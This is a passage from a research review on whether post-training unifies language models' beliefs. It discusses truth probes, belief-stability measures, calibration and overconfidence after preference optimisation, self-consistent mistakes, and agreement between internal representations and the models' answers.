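A model with coherent beliefs should change its judgement in response to relevant information but not to irrelevant information. Schouten and colleagues tested this with school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. They measured how true the model represented one of the answers to be, either on its own or after premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere". In other versions, they declared the premises incorrect, replaced them with unrelated statements, or replaced their letters with random ones.

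Relevant premises changed the probes' probabilities roughly as they should. In Llama 2 7B, one probe gave answers an average probability of 0.50 without premises. With premises, the average rose to 0.78 for answers the premises supported and fell to 0.24 for answers they contradicted. Although this probe was trained only on isolated claims, the direction it learned also responded to evidence in the prompt.

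Irrelevant text had about as large an effect as the real premises. Random letters moved the probability by an average of 1.04 times as much, and unrelated statements by 0.90 times as much. In the best-performing probe trained on examples with premises, these ratios were lower but still 0.52 and 0.58, so part of the problem lay in the probe.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of the premises along the truth direction in Llama 2 13B, to make the model represent the premises as less true. The probability of answers that the premises supported fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and the probability of answers that the premises contradicted rose. The direction therefore seems to have some effect on how the model draws inferences.

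The only comparison of a base and a post-trained model used OLMo 7B and concerned premises that the prompt declared incorrect. Suppose the model gives the December answer a probability of 0.50 with no premise and 0.80 after the statement about the northern hemisphere. The prompt then says that this statement is incorrect, although it is true. A model that relies on its own knowledge should stay at 0.80. One that accepts the prompt's word should return to 0.50 or go lower. Schouten and colleagues measured the departure from each ideal as a multiple of the premise's normal effect:

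*failure to accept the prompt = (probability after the denial − probability with no premise) ÷ normal effect, or zero if this is negative*

*failure to keep to its own view = | probability after the denial − probability after the affirmed premise | ÷ normal effect*

Staying at 0.80 scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while returning to 0.50 scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned model leaned more towards accepting the prompt than the base model did. Schouten and colleagues infer that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

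This result counts somewhat against belief unification. If a false remark in the prompt can override what the model knows about New York, the model's judgement will change from one conversation to another. But a person asked to suppose something false can reason from it without believing it, and a probe may not distinguish supposing from believing. The result also comes from a single pair of models from early 2024.

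### Graded belief stability

Dies and colleagues developed a measure of how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. They start from the idea that believing a claim means giving it a high enough probability. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb adds that the probability should stay high enough when the believer supposes any other claim they don't reject. Dies and colleagues measure the degree to which a belief meets this condition, which Leitgeb treats as all-or-nothing.

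Their probe gives every statement a probability of being true, false or neither. The model counts as believing a statement if "true" is the most probable of the three, and as undecided if "neither" is. The stability of a belief c is then

*stability of c = number of claims x for which P(c | x) > t ÷ total number of claims x*

where x ranges over all the other claims that the model either believes or is undecided about, P(c | x) is the probability of c given x, and t is the belief threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gives to anything the model counts as believing.

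Suppose a model gives "*Seinfeld* originally aired on NBC" a probability of 0.90 and has a threshold of 0.50. There are four other claims that it doesn't reject:

| Claim supposed to be true | Model's attitude to it | Probability of the *Seinfeld* claim, given this |
|---|---|---|
| *Friends* originally aired on NBC | believes | 0.92 |
| *Cheers* originally aired on NBC | believes | 0.91 |
| *The Simpsons* originally aired on Fox | believes | 0.88 |
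| *Seinfeld* originally aired on ABC | undecided | 0.35 |

Three of the four probabilities are above the threshold, so the belief has a stability of 75%. The model might also give the claim about *The Simpsons* a probability of 0.90, but if that probability stays above the threshold whichever other claim the model supposes, the belief has a stability of 100%. The two beliefs have the same probability in isolation, but the first is less stable because the model still treats a rival claim as possible.

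The researchers estimated the probability of c given x by training a second probe to classify sentences of the form "Given x, c". They did this for 12 instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", so that they would be neither true nor false. For city locations, each model had more than 600 beliefs, which the researchers tested against about 1,200 other claims.

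Half of the tuned models had an average stability above 88% for cities, 74% for words and 71% for medicines. A belief's probability explained less than half the variation in its stability. Models also tended to agree on which beliefs were unusually stable or fragile for their probability. Neither the number of parameters nor layers consistently predicted stability.

### What the stability score may really measure

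In the *Seinfeld* example, the fragile belief competes with a real alternative. But most pairs in the city data concern different cities, and Surat's location has no bearing on Oslo's. A low score on this data probably means mostly that an unrelated sentence changed the probe's reading, much as random letters did in Schouten and colleagues' experiments.

The training labels for the second probe add to this concern. Dies and colleagues gave "Given x, c" the same label as c if x was labelled "true" or "neither", and the label "neither" if x was "false". The correct label is therefore always "true" when c is true and x isn't false, so a perfect probe would give almost every true belief a stability near 100%, however the model represents the relation between the two claims. A rise in stability could mean either that a model's beliefs support one another better or that the probe can more easily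 detect truth in a sentence with two statements.

The threshold can also change the result, because a single borderline belief sets it. If one such belief lowered the threshold in the example to 0.34, the stability of the *Seinfeld* claim would rise from 75% to 100%, even if its own probabilities stayed the same. In the tuned models, thresholds ranged from about 0.36 to 0.56.

Dies and colleagues also estimated the conditional probabilities differently, using the sentence "x and c". This ranked beliefs in a broadly similar order but raised most stability scores to nearly 100%. Reversing the sentence to "c and x" changed the estimates, although the two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers attribute this to how a model processes words in sequence and don't take it as evidence of inconsistent beliefs. They conclude that the ranking of beliefs by stability is more trustworthy than the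 scores themselves.

### Twelve matched pairs

Dies and colleagues repeated their tests on the base version of each of the 12 tuned models. For each pair of models and each subject, they calculated the average change in stability across the claims that both versions believed. Instruction tuning was associated with higher stability in 28 of the 36 comparisons. The size of the change varied considerably, and some comparisons showed a decrease. For city locations, for instance, tuning was associated with much lower stability in Llama 3.2 3B and much higher stability in Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model.

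This is the broadest matched evidence on internal coherence described here. Including only shared beliefs was sensible, because tuned models could otherwise have seemed more coherent simply by dropping their most fragile beliefs. But the 36 comparisons are not fully independent, since each pair of models appears three times and all the pairs were tested on the same statements.

The researchers also didn't match the beliefs by probability in this comparison. A tuned model may believe the same claims as its base version but give them higher probabilities, which would tend to raise its stability, much as better accuracy can raise paraphrase consistency. Pairing each belief with one of equal probability in the other version would show how much of the increase remains. Some of the difference could also come from the measurement, because each version had its own probes and threshold, and the tuned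 models were given statements in a chat template, which base models aren't trained on.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

For each pair of claims x and c, Dies and colleagues checked whether the probabilities for x, c and "Given x, c" were consistent with one another. Under their rule for conditionals, "Given x, c" can be false only when c is false, so it would be incoherent to give c a 2% chance of being false and "Given x, c" a 6% chance of being false.

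Exact coherence was extremely rare. In the tuned models, at most 0.21% of the pairs for any model and subject met all the conditions. This low rate exaggerates the incoherence, as the example above shows. When a model believes a claim, it assigns very little probability to the claim being false, so even a small difference between two readings breaks the condition.

Dies and colleagues calculated a more informative measure: how far the probabilities would have to move, on average, to become coherent. For the typical tuned model, this distance was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. The distances were slightly larger in the base models and varied more from model to model.

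Taken at face value, this means that base models are nearly as coherent as tuned ones, which supports the third view better than belief unification. But the labels used to train the probes follow the rule for conditionals perfectly, so a probe that always recovered those labels would be perfectly coherent whatever the model believed. The small distances may therefore partly reflect the probes' accuracy. The researchers also checked only one pair of claims at a time, which can miss inconsistencies among three or more. For example, any two of the claims "exactly one of A and B is true", "exactly one of B and C is true" and "exactly one of A and C is true" can be true together, but all three cannot.

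### Stability and resistance to a doubtful user

If stability affects a model's behavior, the model should give up less stable beliefs more easily when questioned. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stabilities. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then expressed doubt three times, for example by asking it to double-check. After each challenge, they measured how much the probability of its original answer had moved in either direction.

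In the tuned models, less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was typically about one to three percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The association is therefore weak, though fairly consistent in direction.

In the base models, the differences were smaller still and clustered around zero. This may be because post-training connects the internal representation to the model's behaviour. Dies and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because the test is a conversation with instructions, and base models haven't learned to take part in one. The base models also received the conversation as a plain transcript instead of in a chat template. Du's results support this caution. The truth direction strongly affected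 the base Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt contained worked examples, so at least one base model already had this connection.

Holding to a belief when a user doubts it isn't always good. A model that never abandoned a mistaken belief would be very stable but not reliable, and Dies and colleagues advise against treating stability as a score to maximise.

### Changing the probe and changing the prompt

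An earlier study examined what happens to a model's beliefs when it has to treat other kinds of statement as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 21 models, including base and chat versions. They used fictional statements that a model has probably seen, such as one placing SpongeBob's home town of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and statements with invented names that it almost certainly hasn't seen. They then counted how many ordinary true statements lost their status as beliefs:

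*retraction rate = beliefs lost after the change ÷ beliefs held before it*

Invented statements generally caused more retractions than fictional ones, especially when the researchers measured the models' answers. In those tests, retraction rates often exceeded 50%. These conclusions concern the familiarity of the added statements, not the effect of post-training, but the study is relevant to comparisons of base and post-trained models because it used "retraction" for the results of two very different interventions.

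In the probe test, the researchers retrained the probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. The model didn't change, and neither did its activations for the ordinary statements. A retraction therefore means that the probe's boundary between "true" and "not true" moved past a statement, perhaps because the statement's activations resemble those of statements the probe now had to classify differently. It doesn't mean that the model revised a belief, because the model was never given the new assumption.

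In the behavioural test, the researchers placed 100 of the fictional or invented statements in the prompt and asked the model whether an ordinary statement was true, false or neither. Here the model did process new text, and its answer may have changed for many reasons. A hundred sentences about places that don't exist might lead it to treat the next place as nonexistent too, or to treat the conversation as fiction. This would be reasonable for a base model, because its task is to predict how an odd document continues.

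If post-training reduced retractions in the probe test, it would have changed how the model arranges statements internally. If it reduced them only in the behavioural test, it might just have taught the model to judge the last statement separately from the text above it. Researchers could make the tests more comparable by putting the same 100 statements in the prompt, recording the activations for the ordinary statement that follows, and applying a probe without retraining it.

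### How the three views compare with this evidence

Du's results suggest that the base model already had much of the single representation of truth that post-training should create according to belief unification. A weaker version of the view, in which post-training improves an existing representation, could still be true. The higher stability in 28 of 36 comparisons and the slightly smaller distance from coherence in tuned models support this version. Fierro and colleagues' finding about how instruction-tuned models represent paraphrases supports it more weakly. All three results could also arise because the information becomes easier to read.

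In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction classified statements on unfamiliar subjects with between 77% and 97% accuracy. That isn't what we would expect from a badly fragmented representation, so it is evidence against the surface-uniformity view's premise that representations are fragmented both before and after post-training. Sharpening the final output also can't directly explain the rise in stability, because Dies and colleagues took activations from well before the last layer. Something similar could happen inside the network, though, if post-training pushes true and false statements further apart. A belief could then stay above the threshold more often without fitting any better with the others.

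The third view fits Du's evidence best. The base model has a usable truth direction that survives post-training, and researchers can use it to steer both versions. The evidence gives less support to the view's claim that post-training mainly changes the link between representation and output, because with worked examples in the prompt, this link was already nearly as strong in the base model as in the Instruct model. Du also found new representations, which suggests that post-training does more than change how a model expresses the same judgements.

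This evidence doesn't rule out that a base model contains the beliefs of several speakers. Du's prompts all began with two true and two false statements, each correctly labeled, which makes it likely that the speaker is accurate. A truth direction measured in that setting may not control the model's answers when the prompt resembles a conspiracy site. The probe might still classify the vaccine claim as true while the model, writing as the site's author, denies it.

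To test this, researchers could apply the base model's truth direction to both versions, which Du's transfer results make possible, and so avoid comparing different probes. They could then present a claim and its negation in several wordings, some typical of a health agency and others of a conspiracy site. If the internal verdict changes with the apparent speaker in the base model but not in the post-trained model, post-training has made the model's internal representation of truth more consistent. If the verdict stays the same in both and only the base model's answers change, the base model already had a consistent internal judgement, and post-training changed which speaker expresses it.

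## Whether answers, probabilities and stated confidence agree

Preference optimisation usually makes a model overconfident, in that it gives its most common answer more often than that answer is right. Instruction tuning alone seems to cause much less overconfidence. A post-trained model's stated confidence is often more accurate than the confidence implied by the spread of its sampled answers, so the two measures don't match. Most of this evidence compares confidence with whether the answers are correct, and few researchers have checked whether post-training brings a model's different expressions of confidence closer to each other.

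A researcher can measure a model's judgement on a question in at least four ways: sample many answers and count them, look up the probability the model gives each answer, ask the model how confident it is, or show it an answer and ask whether that answer is right. If a single judgement determines the output, these measurements should agree. For example, if a model answers "NBC" in 70 of 100 samples when asked which network first aired *Seinfeld*, it should say it is about 70% confident in that answer, and should give "true" a probability of about 70% when asked whether the answer is correct.

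When an answer is one word, the share of samples that give it matches its token probability whatever the model believes, because the program draws the samples from those probabilities. Stated confidence is more informative because the model gives it in response to a separate question. Suppose 70% of the writers a base model imitates think NBC aired *Seinfeld*, 30% think ABC did, and all of them are certain. The model's samples will split 70–30. But if it has just answered "NBC" and the researcher asks how confident it is, it should continue as the same writer and claim nearly 100%. If the model instead had a single judgement and was 70% confident in NBC, it would state 70%.

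The test works only on questions where the model is uncertain. If post-training sharpens the distribution until 99% of sampled answers are NBC, and also teaches the model to sound confident, the readings will agree at close to 100% even if the underlying judgements haven't changed.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right about as often as its confidence implies. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is 90% confident on 100 questions and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. A low calibration error doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that guesses at true-or-false questions and always states 50% confidence is perfectly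 calibrated.

In 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots showing that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less closely after post-training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found the same general pattern in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B, models that outsiders can examine. They suggest that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the preferred answer instead of matching its probabilities to how often each answer is right.

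A longer answer can have a low probability just because there are many ways to phrase it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured calibration over meanings. They drew 50 responses to each question, reduced each response to a short answer, and grouped the answers that meant the same thing:

*semantic confidence = responses in the largest group ÷ all responses*

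If 35 of the 50 responses mean NBC, the semantic confidence is 70%. If a model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident. Every prompt included five worked examples, so the base models had a clear indication of the task.

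A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B best isolates the effect of training stage. The base model and the version with only instruction tuning were both fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was much worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods it compared, and that further fine-tuning designed to improve calibration reduced the error.

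### Why reward produces overconfidence

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of training penalises. Pretraining and instruction tuning penalise a model for giving the actual text low probability. If a base model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, it could reduce this penalty by lowering its confidence to 60%. Training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed.

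Training on reward has no such effect. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each question, its favourite is right 60% of the time and the other is right 40% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1:

| Probability given to the favourite answer | Average pretraining loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.696 | 0.54 |
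| 99% | 1.848 | 0.598 |

The loss is lowest when confidence matches accuracy, but the reward keeps rising as the model approaches certainty. Sampled accuracy also rises, from 52% to nearly 60%, because the model gives its better guess more often. In this example, post-training makes the model badly overconfident without changing its most likely answer to any question.

The explanation depends on the model being able to predict its own answers before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of their final answers from the question alone. The more easily a model could learn this, the better calibrated it was. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were poorly calibrated because they couldn't predict their answers before working them out. They were underconfident, since their most common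 answer was nearly always right but many samples made mistakes and reached a different one. When a model reasons before answering, a wide spread of answers may therefore reflect mistakes in the reasoning more than doubt about the conclusion.

### What calibration says about belief

A badly calibrated model can still have one set of beliefs. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches the facts, whereas belief unification is whether its answers come from the same judgement. A person can be far too sure of their opinions, and wrong about many of them, but still hold them consistently.

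Good calibration isn't evidence of a single judgement either. In the example of the disagreeing writers, if the majority is right on 70% of the questions that divide writers 70–30, a model that reproduces the split will be perfectly calibrated on those questions, even though none of the writers it imitates is 70% confident in any answer. The base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests may have had graded beliefs of their own or may have reproduced disagreements in their training text, and we can't tell which from their calibration.

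If post-training only sharpened all of a model's probabilities by the same amount, researchers could restore its calibration by raising them all to a suitable power. When Tian and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT, its calibration error on science questions fell only from 0.256 to 0.180. The remaining error may be due to something other than sharpening, or to how they measured the probabilities. They estimated each probability from ten samples, so any question with ten identical answers received a confidence of exactly 100%, which no power can reduce.

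*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a more successful method, which uses a base model to adjust a post-trained model's confidence without labelled answers. On a set of medical questions, it reduced the calibration error of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with instruction tuning and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. This suggests that post-training distorts confidence in a fairly regular way. The method also reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% using Gemma 3 12B, a base model from a different developer, so its success doesn't show that a post-trained model has kept its own base model's judgements.

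### Asking the model how sure it is

Tian and colleagues also asked post-trained models to state the probability that their answers were correct. They compared this with the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. In a third method, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess with the highest probability.

| Calibration error (lower is better) | From samples | Stated with one guess | Stated with four guesses |
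|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, trivia | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, science | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in every row, and on science questions it improved greatly when the model had to consider alternatives. But with one guess, both Claude models that Tian and colleagues tested had larger errors on science questions when they stated their confidence than when the researchers estimated it from samples.

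These results suggest that post-trained models can keep some information about their own reliability that their repeated answers no longer show. This fits the view that post-training mainly changes how a model expresses its beliefs. It counts against the idea that a single degree of confidence determines all of a post-trained model's outputs, since different measures of that confidence couldn't have such different errors if they matched. But Tian and colleagues didn't report comparable figures for base models' stated confidence, so we can't tell whether post-training created the mismatch or reduced a larger one.

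A model could also lower its calibration error by stating lower confidence on every answer, without getting better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Tian and colleagues used a second measure, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On trivia, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 0.865 with confidence estimated from samples and 0.793 with stated confidence. Taking the most common of ten answers may have made the sampled answers more accurate, which would also raise the score, but the result is a reason not to treat stated confidence as the model's actual belief.

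Developers can train stated confidence directly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model end its reasoning with an answer and a probability p that the answer was correct. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is a, its average reward is

*a(2p − p²) − (1 − a)p² = 2ap − p²*

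The average reward is highest when the stated confidence p equals the accuracy a. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. After this training, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%.

Reinforcement learning therefore produces overconfidence when the reward depends only on the answer, but it need not do so with other rewards. Guo and colleagues looked at the model's activations and concluded that confidence training had sharpened a confidence signal that was already there. Their "base" model is the model before confidence training, and it may already have had other post-training, so the signal may not date from pretraining.

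### Whether a model accepts its own answers

A model may name NBC as the network that first aired *Seinfeld* and then, when asked whether NBC is the correct answer, say that it isn't. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) calls this a failure of generator-validator consistency. A model acts as a generator when it produces an answer and as a validator when it judges one. The paper found low consistency even in the best models of the time. Fine-tuning models specifically to make their answers and verdicts agree, without labelled data, increased consistency on six tasks and improved the answers, the verdicts or both.

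Training can therefore make these two readings agree when developers aim for it. Ordinary preference optimisation does not directly reward agreement, because it scores each response separately. The readings could still converge as a side effect, for example if post-training makes facts easier to retrieve.

Asking a model whether its own answer is true doesn't always give a better-calibrated estimate of confidence than counting how often it gives that answer across repeated samples. When Tian and colleagues compared the two methods on ChatGPT, asking gave a calibration error of 0.164 on trivia and 0.312 on science questions, slightly worse than the 0.140 and 0.256 from counting.

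A comparison of base and post-trained models would need to ask each model to judge rival answers as well as its own, because a model that tends to say "yes" would approve them all. The base model would also need balanced worked examples, because post-trained models are much more likely to have been trained to judge proposed answers.

### When every sample says the same thing

Many systems detect mistakes by sampling several answers and treating disagreement as a sign of doubt. This method can't flag a mistake when all the samples agree. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten responses to each question in a set from TruthfulQA and grouped them by how many pairs of neighbouring words they shared. All ten responses fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3 14B and on 28.5% for the post-trained version.

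When all of a model's sampled answers to a question fall into one group, their spread can't help identify wrong answers. Liu found that token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, still helped slightly. Wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the model's probabilities may reflect some uncertainty even when its sampled answers agree.

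These readings don't necessarily conflict, because token entropy also rises when a model is uncertain only about phrasing. Token entropy is evidence of remaining uncertainty about the facts only to the extent that it predicts mistakes, and 60% is a weak result.

Liu also followed the Mistral-based Zephyr models through training. The share of questions on which all responses fell into one group rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration in the same family also deteriorated at the DPO stage, so preference optimisation is a likely cause of both changes there. Results differed under other training recipes. The share was only 0.5% in a Tülu 3 model that had gone through DPO and reinforcement learning, while Olmo 3 Think lost most of its diversity during instruction tuning. The share also depends on how responses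 are grouped. In Liu's main test of a post-trained model, a method based on word overlap put all ten responses in one group on 40% of questions, while one based on embeddings did so on 79%.

### Settled mistakes

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They took the model's most probable response, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and called the mistake self-consistent if all 16 responses meant the same thing. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer other mistakes than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent mistakes or slightly more.

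The low temperature makes errors more likely to be labelled self-consistent. If a model gives one answer a probability of 80% and the only other answer 20%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 94%. All 15 samples would then agree about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% at a temperature of 1. The model may therefore be quite unsure about some of its self-consistent errors.

Tan and colleagues tested how well several methods could distinguish mistakes from correct answers. The scores below are the ranges across four models and two sets of questions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

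| Method | Self-consistent mistakes | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of sampled answers | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| The model's verdict on its answer | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |

Tan and colleagues selected these mistakes because the models' sampled answers varied little, so sampling couldn't reveal them. More interestingly, the models' own verdicts also became less reliable. When a model repeats a wrong answer and then endorses it, the two measures agree, roughly as we would expect if the model had a settled false belief. The probe still found some difference between these mistakes and correct answers. That difference may reflect doubt that the model doesn't express, or the probe may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

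Tan and colleagues suggest that such mistakes could come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases that supervised training introduces. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't separate these causes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent mistake, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This is some evidence that the mistakes don't come from misconceptions every model absorbs, but the Llama model is five times larger and could probably answer many of the questions correctly.

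Measuring self-consistent mistakes in both a base model and its post-trained version would help distinguish beliefs the base model already held from guesses that post-training made consistent. If the base model gives the wrong answer ABC in 60% of samples and the post-trained version gives it in all of them, post-training has made an uncertain mistake consistent. If the base model already answers ABC nearly every time, across several wordings of the question, the mistake probably dates from pretraining.

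### A claim and its negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) checked whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For each label, they asked whether it was correct and whether it was incorrect, then calculated the negation gap.

Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities were measured both from the probability it assigned to "yes" and "no" as its first token and from the numbers it wrote when asked for probabilities.

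| Qwen3.8-27B, 480 pairs | First-token probabilities | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average negation gap | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of the two probabilities | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs where "no" was more likely for both | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs where "yes" was more likely for both | 4 | 47 |

The model tended to reject both a statement and its negation when judged by its first token, but leaned towards accepting both when judged by its stated probabilities, so the direction of its apparent bias depended on the measure used. The stated probabilities were more coherent on average, but they were also coarse, with 0.05 and 0.95 making up 70% of them.

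This compares two readings of one released model, so it can't show whether post-training made either reading more coherent. It does show that if a study took first-token probabilities from the base model and stated probabilities from the post-trained model, the change of method could look like an effect of training.

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a closed model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its developer says it trained Jev with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. Jev's average negation gap was only 0.064. But when Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, when they should have summed to 1 because exactly one label could be right. Evidently, a model can handle negation well and still give inconsistent probabilities across a larger set of answers.

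Such failures also occur without the word "not". In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked three small instruction-tuned models for the probabilities of opposite claims, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue" when no other colour was possible. The probabilities often failed to sum to one, and the discrepancy was two to ten times larger than the effect of a paraphrase. A model can therefore give stable answers to paraphrases but incompatible answers to opposite claims, as the surface-uniformity view predicts. The experiment didn't include base models, so we can't attribute this pattern to post-training.

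Imel and Qi also show that a researcher can easily make such answers coherent by adjusting them afterwards. If a model assigns a probability of 0.68 to a claim and 0.50 to its opposite, averaging 0.68 with 1 − 0.50 gives 0.59 for the claim and therefore 0.41 for its opposite. These sum to one by construction, whatever the model believes.

### What the model represents and what it answers

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the most direct evidence here on whether post-training changes the agreement between readings. It compares six base models with their post-trained versions, measuring how well a probe can read a property from each model's activations and how well the model's own answers reflect that property.

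One property was the truth of statements with and without negation. The probes identified true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave poor answers about negated statements, and post-training corrected these answers. Laubrock then exchanged activations between the base and post-trained versions to find where the correction happened. By the middle layers, the correction was mainly at the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced.

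This supports the view that post-training changes how a model expresses what it already represents. But the base models' answers may have been poor partly because of the prompt, as in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, so some of the correction might be possible without training.

Post-training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes again distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order. On average, post-training made the answers worse, lowering a measure of how well they separated the two kinds of text by about a third of a standard deviation.

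He also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. If that share rises from 50% to 80%, the odds that a randomly chosen text came from an AI rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so a coherent judge should multiply its own odds for each text by four. Base models generally adjusted their probabilities too little, while most post-trained models adjusted them too much. Post-training made the models respond more strongly to the information, but not more accurately.

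In a final experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages. The training seems to have linked the answers to features that distinguish human from AI writing in the news but indicate the opposite in chats. If it had given the model a general habit of answering from its best internal evidence, we would expect its answers on chat messages to improve too.
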